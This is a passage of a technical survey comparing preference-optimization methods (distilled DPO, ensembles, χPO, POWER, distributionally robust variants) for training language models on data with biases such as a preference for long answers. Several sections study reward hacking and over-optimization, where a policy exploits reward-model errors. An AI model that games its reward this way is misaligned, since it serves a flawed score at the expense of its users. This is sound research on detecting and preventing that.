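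( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − β [log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))] )².

The difference in implicit rewards then has to match the difference in scores. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5 and β = 1, the loss reaches zero when the policy has multiplied the odds of the higher-scoring response by 2.7, and rises if the policy goes further. On a pair with a single label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy goes further, so its implicit rewards can grow towards infinity.

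The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't keep the gaps between the reward model's scores small either. But in practice a reward model gives finite scores, and developers can regularise it, stop its training early, or inspect it before they train a policy on it. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, because users never run it. Distillation needs no labels, so developers can add as many unlabelled pairs as they have the compute to score.

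IPO also has a finite target, but it sets the same target for every pair. Suppose that target is a gap of one, and the dataset compares a good summary with a fair one and the fair one with a poor one. IPO can meet both targets, which puts good and poor two apart. If we add a correct label that good beats poor, that pair also gets a target of one, and the best compromise puts them only 1.33 apart. The extra evidence that good beats poor has shrunk the gap between them. Distillation avoids this problem because its targets are differences between one reward model's scores, so the target for good against poor always equals the sum of the other two.

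Like DPO, distillation constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, so both probabilities can fall together. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the same policy as maximising the reward with a KL penalty if the pairs cover every possible response, which no real dataset does.

Distillation also copies the reward model's biases. If 73% of annotators pick the padded exercise answer, a reward model that fits their votes scores it 1 higher, and the distilled policy learns the same preference it would under DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that a length bias can distort the size of the scores without changing the ranking, so benchmark accuracy may not reveal it. For example, suppose the better response is 2 points better in every pair, and the reward model adds a point for the longer one. The reward model's gap is 3 when the better response is longer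 and 1 when it is shorter. It still ranks every pair correctly, but distillation teaches the policy the extra point for length.

Developers can correct an explicit reward model before they use it to train the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a reward model with two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to. Keeping only the second output brought the correlation with length close to zero and largely preserved accuracy. Developers could distill from such a model, or from one trained on counterfactual pairs.

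### Training against several reward models

Developers who don't know which reward model to trust can use a set S of plausible ones. Fisch and colleagues start from this objective:

max over π of min over r in S of [ average r under π − average r under π_ref − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The policy's score is its improvement over the reference policy under the least favourable reward model. If the reference policy's score were not subtracted, a reward model that gives every response a low score would always be the least favourable.

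Suppose the reference policy is accurate half the time and long half the time, independently. Two reward models both score accurate answers 1 point higher, but the first also scores long answers 1 point higher, while the second scores them 1 point lower. With β = 1, a policy trained on the first model alone would be accurate 73% of the time and long 73% of the time. Under the max-min objective, a shift towards either long or short answers lowers the score from one of the models. The best policy therefore learns only the shared preference for accuracy, and is accurate 73% of the time and long 50% of the time.

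If both models give long answers a higher reward, one by 1 and the other by 0.5, the best policy writes long answers 62% of the time, as it would if developers had used only the less biased model. Pessimism removes a bias only if some model in the set lacks it or has the opposite bias. Adding more models isn't always safer, because a set whose models also score accuracy differently would leave the policy close to the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

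### An offline version

The max-min objective averages rewards over the policy's own responses, which an offline method doesn't have. To get around this, Fisch and colleagues first ask what the best policy π_r for a single reward model r achieves. Substituting r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z into the objective cancels Z and the KL penalty, and leaves

β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

The least favourable reward model is then the one whose best policy is closest to the reference policy by this measure, and they conclude that this policy solves the pessimistic problem.

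The proof by Fisch and colleagues swaps the order of the max and the min. They justify the swap by the shape of the objective, but it also requires the set of reward models to include every weighted average of its members. If the set contains only two reward models, the two orders can give different results. The table shows how often each policy writes long answers in the example.

| Length preferences of the two reward models | Max-min policy | Closest single-model policy |
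|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 50% | 73% or 27% (equally close) |
| +1 and −0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| +1 and +0.5 | 62% | 62% |

If the set also includes the weighted averages, then in each of the first two rows one average has no length preference, and both versions give 50%.

In training, the search for the closest policy becomes a penalty:

L = min over r in S of (distillation loss for r) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

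The KL divergence here is the forward KL, which runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. It penalises a policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy would write. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses 50% probability each, and training lowers one of them to 1%. The forward KL is then 1.61, while the usual KL is 0.64. As that probability approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the usual KL never exceeds 0.69.

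For each batch, the minimum in this loss selects the reward model that the policy already matches best. On some pairs, the policy can therefore follow a model that favours longer responses, and on others, one that favours shorter ones.

Even with only one reward model in the set, the penalty can still be interpreted as a pessimistic guard against every reward model with similar scores. Adding the same penalty to the ordinary DPO loss gives pessimistic DPO, which guards against every implicit reward that fits the labels almost as well as the best one. It also avoids infinite rewards, because very large rewards fit only slightly better than moderate ones. But the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy whatever made it move, so it has no special effect on length.

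### Summaries with a planted length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an oracle reward model on human preferences and relabelled every pair with it, so they could score the trained policies by the same standard as the labels. The oracle preferred the longer summary, meaning one with at least 10% more tokens, in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20%, 30%, and so on up to 80% of the time.

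All of these labels are correct by the oracle's standard. The bias comes from which pairs the researchers included, so the experiment tests a shift between training and deployment more than it tests annotators who reward padding. Because the oracle also tends to score long summaries higher, the 20% set conflicts most with its scores, while the 80% set exaggerates this tendency.

They compared six methods:

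| Method | Source of training signal | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labels | No |
| IPO | Labels | No |
| Pessimistic DPO | Labels | Yes |
| Distilled DPO | One reward model | No |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO | One reward model | Yes |
| Ensemble DPO | Five reward models | Yes |

For ensemble DPO, the researchers drew five subsets from each training set and trained a reward model on each subset. The longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time in the five subsets, respectively. All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model.

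When the longer summary was preferred in half of the pairs or fewer, all three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and ensemble DPO was generally the best. When it was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, distilled DPO with a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO, which uses the penalty without distillation, did not outperform the distillation methods at any level of length bias.

To see why the ensemble helped, the researchers tracked which reward model best matched the policy on each training example. On sets where shorter summaries usually won, the best match was mostly a reward model trained on a subset where longer ones won, and vice versa. This opposite bias helps when the training set favours short summaries, because the oracle does not score them higher. On the 80% set, it pushes the policy towards shorter summaries, which the oracle scores lower. This may explain why a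 single reward model did better there.

Not all of the advantage comes from handling bias, since distillation also beat DPO when the longer summary won exactly half the pairs. The ensemble also used subsets that the researchers had rebalanced by length, which the other methods didn't have. A single reward model trained on the balanced subset might have done as well, but the comparison didn't include one. Rebalancing also reduces the amount of data. In the 20% set, only 6,000 pairs have a longer winner, so a subset where the longer summary wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs.

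The ensemble also depended on the researchers knowing that length was the problem. When they built an ensemble from checkpoints from a single reward model's training run, without splitting the data, they saw no gain. Checkpoints trained on the same pairs probably share the same bias, as in the example where both reward models favoured length.

Tuning may have helped as well. The best value of β fell as the share of wins for longer summaries rose. The researchers chose β on a validation set that they could score with the oracle, but a developer with only biased labels might choose a different value.

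For a test without a planted bias, Fisch and colleagues used the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble DPO against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Distilled DPO against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
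| Distilled DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

The differences are small, and distilled DPO exactly tied with DPO in the direct comparison. Fisch and colleagues call this setting unbiased, although HH-RLHF has the length bias that Park and colleagues measured. The results suggest that distillation does not hurt performance on ordinary data.

### Pessimism about rare responses

Fisch and colleagues use an ensemble to represent uncertainty about length. Most other pessimistic methods represent uncertainty about responses that the data covers thinly, and they differ in how they measure coverage.

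*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the usual KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors on such responses. Its method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. This adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of z over the policy's own responses. As the reward gap grows, z can increase exponentially under DPO but only roughly linearly under χPO.

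The effect depends heavily on how common a response already is. Suppose the learned reward is 1 higher for a padded answer than for a short one, and β = 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the padded answer.

| Padded answer under the reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 96% | 0.9% |
| 50% of the time | over 99.99% | 99.97% |

If the padded answer is rare, the dataset has few votes on it and the gap may be due to chance, so χPO barely shifts the model toward that answer. If it is common, thousands of votes may support the gap, and χPO shifts the model almost as much as DPO does. The gap is then a reliable estimate of what annotators prefer, but χPO cannot detect that they were wrong to prefer padding.

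Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, and the number of pairs it needs grows with the average of π/π_ref for that policy. In the table's example, this average is 2 for a policy that always gives the common padded answer and 1,000 for a policy that always gives the rare answer, so matching the second policy takes 500 times as much data. The proof assumes that votes follow the true reward under the Bradley-Terry model. If the votes are biased, the guarantee applies to the annotators' biased reward instead.

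To test the method, they trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

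At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one training pass, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. χPO did better when training ran longer or the penalty was weaker.

Huang and colleagues also criticise the forward KL penalty. Apart from a constant, this penalty equals the average of −log π over the reference policy's responses, so adding it to DPO amounts to adding some supervised training on those responses. They prove that this combination lacks χPO's guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, and for language models it isn't. Their result is consistent with pessimistic DPO's poor performance on the biased summaries.

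### Ensembles without a named bias

χPO's guarantee requires the responses in the dataset to come from the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop this requirement by using an ensemble of policies. They divide the preference pairs into equal parts and train one policy on each with a DPO-like loss. The combined policy, PEPO, gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member assigns, after adjusting for differences in scale. A response that only one member favours therefore stays rare.

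Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models. For a Llama model, PEPO's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with supervised training. For a Mistral model, the rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, respectively.

Their method doesn't split the data by length, so the policies it combines will tend to share a length bias. Suppose they give the padded answer 68% to 72% of the time. The lowest probability from any policy is then 68% for the padded answer and 28% for the short one, so the combined policy still gives the padded answer about 70% of the time. If developers split the data so that the policies ranged from 20% to 80%, the lowest probability would be 20% for both answers, and the combined policy would favor neither. Fisch and colleagues used this kind of split for their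 reward models.

### POWER and dynamic labels

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) describes two ways chance can distort what a policy learns about rare responses. In type I reward hacking, a poor response wins its few comparisons by chance, and training may then make it common. In type II, a good response that the starting model already favours loses its few comparisons by chance, and training makes the model stop favouring it. The paper proves, using small constructed examples, that DPO, IPO, SimPO and χPO are prone to both problems, with a probability of at least about 10% even in large datasets.

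POWER addresses type I. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function the data allows. The practical version resembles SimPO, which averages over tokens and uses no reference policy. POWER adds a term that raises the probability of chosen responses, and replaces SimPO's fixed margin with one that depends on the lengths of the two responses.

Dynamic labels address type II. Each label starts at 1 and drifts during training towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the policy. For a comparison that is rare in the data, the label reaches that value before the policy has moved far. For a common comparison, the policy learns faster than the label drifts. Rashidinejad and Tian prove, in a simplified setting, that the policy's preference stays near its starting point for rare comparisons and approaches the annotators' vote share for common ones.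 If 73% of a large number of votes favour the padded answer, the policy learns a 73% preference for it.

They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on two prompt collections, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In one setup, a base model learned from existing responses by other models. In the other, a chat model learned from pairs of its own responses, which a reward model had ranked. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

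| Method | HelpSteer2, others' responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, others' responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on other models' responses and slightly better on the model's own, as we'd expect from the assumption behind its guarantee. Dynamic labels improved on plain POWER by 2 to 4 points everywhere. The benefit of POWER's pessimism is less consistent. Compared with SimPO, plain POWER was about 4 points better in two settings and roughly level in the other two.

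These win rates don't show whether a bias in common responses shrank. Averaging over tokens may have affected response length regardless of any pessimism. On UltraFeedback with the model's own responses, POWER with dynamic labels beat DPO by almost 5 points after the length correction, but the uncorrected win rates were nearly the same (43.8% and 43.6%), which suggests that POWER's answers were shorter. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the combination of chance errors and a misspecified reward to future work.

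### Counting comparisons

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, subtract a penalty κ from the estimated reward of each response, so that the robust policy is proportional to

π_DPO · exp(−κ/β).

Developers can apply the correction to a finished DPO policy without retraining it. The penalty on a response is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its number of comparisons. A padded answer with 10,000 comparisons therefore gets about a fiftieth of the penalty of an answer with four, regardless of why it won.

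In a small gridworld, where an agent chose between risky and safe actions, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced constraint violations by 73%. The method did little for a language model. Ahmed and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF and reweighted its outputs by how ambiguous each prompt was. The model ranked 58% of pairs correctly both before and after the reweighting. If the weight depends only on the prompt, as their description suggests, normalizing the probabilities cancels it, so the model's answers can't change. The average gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses rose from 22.0 to 23.1, although a pessimistic correction should make a model less confident.

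### Where a bias meets thin coverage

Caution about rare responses can still limit one effect of a biased dataset. A policy that has learned to prefer longer answers may extend that preference to answers far longer than any in the data, which are rare under the reference policy. Suppose very long answers have a total probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the learned preference gives them a reward 2 higher than ordinary answers. With β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy produces them 99.8% of the time, while the optimal χPO policy produces them about 0.002% of the time. χPO would do much less to prevent a shift from 50-word to 60-word answers if both are common.

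This protection may not last through later online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training can amplify reward hacking during online training, when the model produces responses unlike those the reward model has seen.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) treats overoptimization and verbosity as separate problems. It limits verbosity with the same kind of length penalty as R-DPO.

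## Does training for the worst case help?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a policy to do well on the least favourable dataset near the real one, much as pessimistic methods train it against the least favourable reward model. If P is the distribution of the training pairs, the objective is

min over π of max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of [ average DPO loss under Q ].

D measures the distance between two distributions, and ρ sets how far Q may be from P. The inner maximum is the loss on the nearby distribution where the current policy does worst, and training lowers that loss instead of the average loss on the actual data.

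If D is the KL divergence, the worst distribution has a simple form. It multiplies the weight of each pair by e^(loss/λ), where a smaller λ corresponds to a larger ρ. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), derives the equivalent single objective, known as the dual:

λ log( average of e^(loss/λ) ) + λρ.

In theory, λ should minimize this expression, but in practice researchers fix it in advance and drop the last term.

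In the earlier Dr.DPO example, 90% of pairs have a loss of 0.2 and 10% have a loss of 1.5. With λ = 1, their weights are proportional to 1.22 and 4.48, which raises the high-loss pairs' share of the total weight from 10% to 29% and their share of the gradient with respect to the margin from 32% to 64%. Their share of the weight is only 13% with λ = 5 and almost 100% with λ = 0.1. Dr.DPO weights pairs in the opposite direction and cuts the high-loss pairs' share of the weight to 3%.

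### When the worst case is the unbiased case

Upweighting badly fitted pairs helps most when the labels are right and the policy has learned a shortcut. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and the policy has learned only to give it a 70% probability of being better. The policy's loss is 0.36 on pairs where the longer response is better and 1.20 on pairs where the shorter one is. With λ = 1, upweighting raises the second group's share of the total weight from 30% to 50%. Length then no longer predicts the label, so the policy can reduce its loss only by learning what makes a response better.

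DRO can also help with biased labels if the set of nearby distributions includes an unbiased one. Suppose all the responses are equally good, but annotators pick the longer one 70% of the time. A dataset where the longer one wins half the time has a KL divergence of 0.087 from the annotators' dataset. If ρ is at least 0.087, the best policy ignores length, because its loss is 0.693 on every dataset in the set, while a policy with any length preference has a higher loss on at least one.

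However, a set that large also includes datasets with weaker evidence about quality. We can see this by fixing λ and training a flexible policy on many votes. If annotators choose a response with probability q, the policy's probability s for that response minimises

q · s^(−1/λ) + (1 − q) · (1 − s)^(−1/λ),

so its odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, this is a square root. A 70% preference for padding falls to 60%, but a 90% preference for accuracy also falls to 75%. Both reward gaps are halved, so padding matters as much relative to accuracy as before. A stronger KL penalty has the same limitation.

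With label noise, the worst case may consist mostly of errors. If the policy gives 95% probability to the clearly better response in a pair and the label is flipped, the pair gets a weight of 20 at λ = 1. A correct vote for a short response to which the policy gives 30% gets a weight of 3.3. In the biased dataset of 1,000 pairs described at the start, annotators chose the better response in 60% of the pairs where it was the shorter one. DRO with λ = 1 would lower the policy's preference for the better response in those pairs to 55%, because it upweights wrong votes as well as right ones.

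Reweighting also can't supply missing comparisons. If the longer response won every pair, no set of weights can create a pair that the shorter one won. And if a policy can fit every single-label pair perfectly, all the losses approach zero and the weights become equal again.

### Shifts in whole pairs and in prompts

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, allow everything in a preference pair to shift: the prompt, the two responses and the label. Their KLDPO uses the exponential weights above. Their WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into another. Moving each point slightly raises the loss by roughly its slope times the distance, so WDPO approximates the worst case with a penalty on the slope:

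average DPO loss + ρ · √(average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input).

The penalty makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in the input. But a padded answer can differ from a plain one by dozens of words, so the penalty may not reduce a preference for padding.

For log-linear policies, the proven bound on the error in the learned weights shrinks as n^(−1/4) with worst-case training, where n is the number of preference pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The error is also measured relative to the best robust policy, which may still be biased.

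In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded expressions of fear, then tested it as the reward shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but got worse as the mixture changed, while both robust methods stayed fairly stable. In the second experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives from the ArmoRM reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five objectives tested, including some not used in training.

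The third experiment used general benchmarks and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. KLDPO with λ = 0.01 scored 75% on IFEval and 22% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 62% and 3% for DPO. But it fell from 44% to 36% on a test of multistep reasoning. The DPO result looks unusually weak. In a similar setup with the same base model and reward model, *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) reports 75% and 20% for ordinary DPO, which is close to KLDPO's scores. Much of KLDPO's gain may therefore have come from avoiding damage during training. At λ = 0.01, raising a pair's loss by 0.05 multiplies its weight by about 150, so a few hard pairs can dominate each update.

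*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses shifts in the prompts. It uses total variation distance, the share of weight that must move to turn one distribution into another. In a batch of ten pairs with this distance limited to ρ = 0.2, the worst case moves all the weight from the two best-fitted pairs to the worst-fitted one, raising its share from 10% to 30%. The method reweights whole pairs, so it can't distinguish a pair with an unusual prompt from one with a wrong label.

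A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on 400,000 pairs and tested on how often it ranked responses correctly. The benchmarks HHH Alignment and MT Bench contain data unlike the training set.

| Training | Same source as training | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| ρ = 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
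| ρ = 1.0 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Accuracy on the training source rose with ρ. Robust training normally gives up some performance on the original distribution, so protection against shifts wouldn't explain this gain. The DPO run may have been undertrained, in which case giving poorly fitted pairs more weight would act partly like a higher learning rate. Too large a ρ clearly does harm. When Mandal and colleagues trained reward models the same way, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, then fell to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1.

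### Changing only the labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that developers know which prompts and responses they collected, so only the preferences are uncertain. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of how often annotators would choose the first response. It allows any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ,

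and trains on the one with the highest loss. If the policy currently favours the first response, this is

p = q − √(ρ q(1 − q)),

or zero if that is negative. If the policy favours the second response, the minus becomes a plus and p is at most one. The DPO-PRO loss for the pair is then

p · ℓ₁ + (1 − p) · ℓ₂,

where ℓ₁ is the DPO loss if the first response is the chosen one and ℓ₂ is the loss if the second is. The formula is exact and takes almost no extra computation.

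The table shows what a flexible policy would learn from a given split of votes.

| Votes for a response | DPO | KL weights, λ = 1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 81% |

DPO-PRO weakens close preferences most and removes any with less than about 65% agreement. This helps if annotators agree strongly about quality but only slightly favour padding. But it also removes a correct preference if only 60% of annotators notice a subtle error, and it leaves most of the bias in place if 90% favour padding. The method also needs several votes per pair or a score from a model. With a single label, the estimated preference probability q is 0 or 1, so the allowed range shrinks to a point and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO unless developers smooth the labels first.

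Kim and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They treated a reward model's preferences as the correct labels and flipped different fractions of them. The table gives the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
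| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

With clean labels, DPO-PRO was 0.5 to 3.4 points worse than DPO, and it was still worse with 30% of labels flipped. It did better only at 60%, where most labels are wrong and a policy benefits from learning less. DPO-PRO compared more favorably on the reward model's own scores, where the two smaller values of ρ beat DPO with clean labels, 32.6% and 31.3% against 29.8%.

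The researchers also trained models to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that has to choose which mothers health workers will phone. With no added flips, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 55.0% with DPO and 35.3% with DPO-PRO. With 30% flipped, the rates were 45.0% and 63.9%. Errors are unlikely to improve DPO-PRO by almost 29 points, so these results are probably very noisy. A later version of the work, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), used Phi-3-mini and compared the resulting call schedules using human-designed reward functions. On this measure, every DPO-PRO setting beat DPO, by up to 6% without added flips, but the win rates from an AI judge were mixed.

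In one example from this task, which may involve a spurious feature, the DPO model was asked to write a reward function favouring young and elderly mothers. Its function also favoured those with little education or a low income. DPO-PRO's function left out income but still favoured mothers with little education.

### Groups of annotators

Group-DRO reweights groups instead of individual pairs:

min over π of max over ω of Σ_g ω_g · (average DPO loss in group g),

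where the weights ω_g add up to one. During training, groups with a higher loss gain weight. If one group prefers short answers and a larger one prefers long ones, this keeps the policy from simply following the larger group.

Ferrara and colleagues used training for the worst case as a baseline in their test with signed answers, where three classes of 20 simulated annotators favoured certain names. On pairs that differed only in the name, the classes voted as follows.

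| Preference | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name over man's | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| Black-coded name over white-coded | 91% | 41% | 71% |

The combined vote for women's names stays between 70% and 73% however we weight the classes. No weighting brings it to the unbiased 50%, so a policy trained for the worst case still learns to prefer women's names. Group-DRO removed 8% of the shift that DPO caused in the smaller model and 4% in the larger one, while BA-DPO removed at least 89% in both.

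The classes disagree about black-coded names, and a mixture with 18% of the weight on class A and 82% on class B would split evenly. If the data contained only these pairs, an ideal Group-DRO policy would be indifferent between the names. In the experiment, Group-DRO removed only 11% of the shift in the smaller model and 18% in the larger one. One likely reason is that the weights depend on each class's total loss, and only about 36% of the votes were on pairs whose names differed in racial coding. A class can have a high loss because it judged harder pairs, even if the policy matches its preferences about names. Training can therefore miss an unbiased weighting even when one exists.

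On the real votes in MultiPref, each of the 227 annotators was a separate group. The smaller model's answers averaged 390 tokens with Group-DRO and 385 with DPO, and the larger model's averaged 381 and 378. In a single run with the smaller model, Ferrara and colleagues also tried moving weight away from the annotators with the highest loss, and the answers averaged 386 tokens. Neither method made answers shorter than DPO did, as we'd expect if most annotators prefer longer answers.

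### Several kinds of shift at once

TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, combines three protections. The outer part reweights groups, as in Group-DRO. Within each group, it searches for small changes to a prompt's embedding (its numerical representation in the model) that raise the loss. It also assumes that a share ρ of each label's probability might belong to the other response, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

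−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0),

where m is the margin. When the policy agrees with the label, this is cDPO's loss with ε = ρ, so it weakens preferences for padding and accuracy alike.

TPO was tested on a dataset of emotional text, with the test data changed in three ways. The first changed the mix of six groups that an algorithm had formed from similar prompts and responses. The second replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and the third changed the mixture of two rewards that determined the labels. The table shows accuracy for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

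| Method | No shift, average | All three shifts, average | All three shifts, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.2% | 78.8% |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9% | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| TPO, all parts | 87.0% | 85.3% | 79.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the prompt changes. Reweighting groups alone did slightly worse than DPO, even for the worst group. Each part on its own lowered performance by one to two points when nothing shifted, but the full method did not. WDPO's advantage also depended on the model. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, its average accuracy was lower than DPO's under every shift. None of these shifts isolated a spurious feature such as length.

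Jian and Yang also flipped training labels on purpose. rDPO did best when the flips were random, as its design would suggest. When they instead flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at higher ones.

### Weighting by closeness to a target

Zhu and colleagues worry that a few mislabelled pairs with very high losses can take over ordinary DRO. Their method, DoRA, trains classifiers to estimate how much the responses in a pair resemble a trusted target distribution, and turns the result into a weight h. The objective becomes

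λ log( average of e^(h · loss/λ) ).

In the earlier example, suppose the pairs with a loss of 1.5 have h = 0.2 and the rest have h = 1. With λ = 1, the first group's share of the weight falls from 29% to 11%, and its gradient is also multiplied by 0.2. DRO then focuses on hard pairs that resemble the target and largely ignores other hard pairs.

In one comparison on HH-RLHF, the researchers added two AI-written responses to each pair and tried the parts of DoRA separately. They used a version of DPO for ranked lists and LIRE, another method that learns from several responses. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4o.

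| Training | List version of DPO | LIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| With DRO only | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| With target weights only | 74.5% | 80.8% |
| With both (DoRA) | 78.0% | 84.0% |

DRO alone made LIRE almost 8 points worse, which fits the concern about outliers. On the original pairs, DoRA's advantage over corrections for label noise was less clear. With Mistral-7B, DoRA had a win rate of 75.4%, compared with 74.8% for DPO and 77.8% for rDPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DoRA had 75.4%, DPO 72.9% and rDPO 74.2%.

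DoRA can remove a bias only if the target doesn't have it. In these experiments, the classifiers learned to recognise the dataset's own chosen responses. If annotators chose longer responses, a classifier can use length to identify target responses, and DoRA may then give more weight to pairs with long responses. Developers could instead train the classifiers on a small set of responses checked for padding and flattery. The target also has to be reasonably consistent. On UltraFeedback, where the chosen responses come from many models, DoRA lowered the length-corrected win rate of the list version of DPO from 18.8% to 18.3%.

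## How are methods tested on biased and unbiased data?

Researchers usually test a correction by adding a bias to the training data themselves, so that they know how strong it is and which labels are right. They choose a feature that shouldn't matter, make it predict the label to a set degree, and train policies with and without the correction. Varying the strength of the bias also matters, because a method that always favours short answers will look good if the added bias favours long ones. Fisch and colleagues varied how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, so their test could have exposed such a method.

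Researchers then give the policy up to three tests, in which the correlation holds, is absent or is reversed. In their hotel task, Moya and colleagues kept the prices, ratings and correct answers the same in all three tests and changed only the irrelevant details, so the questions were equally hard. After ordinary DPO, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chose correctly 96.1% of the time when the correlation held, 60.9% when it was absent and 12.7% when it was reversed.

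The reversed test isn't enough to show that a bias has been removed. A policy that has learned to avoid large lobbies does well on it, because the worse hotels now have the large lobbies. In a test with no correlation between lobby size and hotel quality, a preference in either direction only causes mistakes, so this test can distinguish a removed bias from an inverted one.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

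Suppose a policy is right on 95% of pairs that follow the bias (the longer response is better) and 40% of pairs that oppose it (the shorter one is better). If a share s of the test pairs follow the bias, its accuracy is

0.95s + 0.40(1 − s).

The table compares it with a policy that is right on 80% of both kinds.

| Pairs that follow / oppose the bias | Biased policy | Unbiased policy |
|---|---|---|
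| 80% / 20% | 84% | 80% |
| 50% / 50% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 20% / 80% | 51% | 80% |

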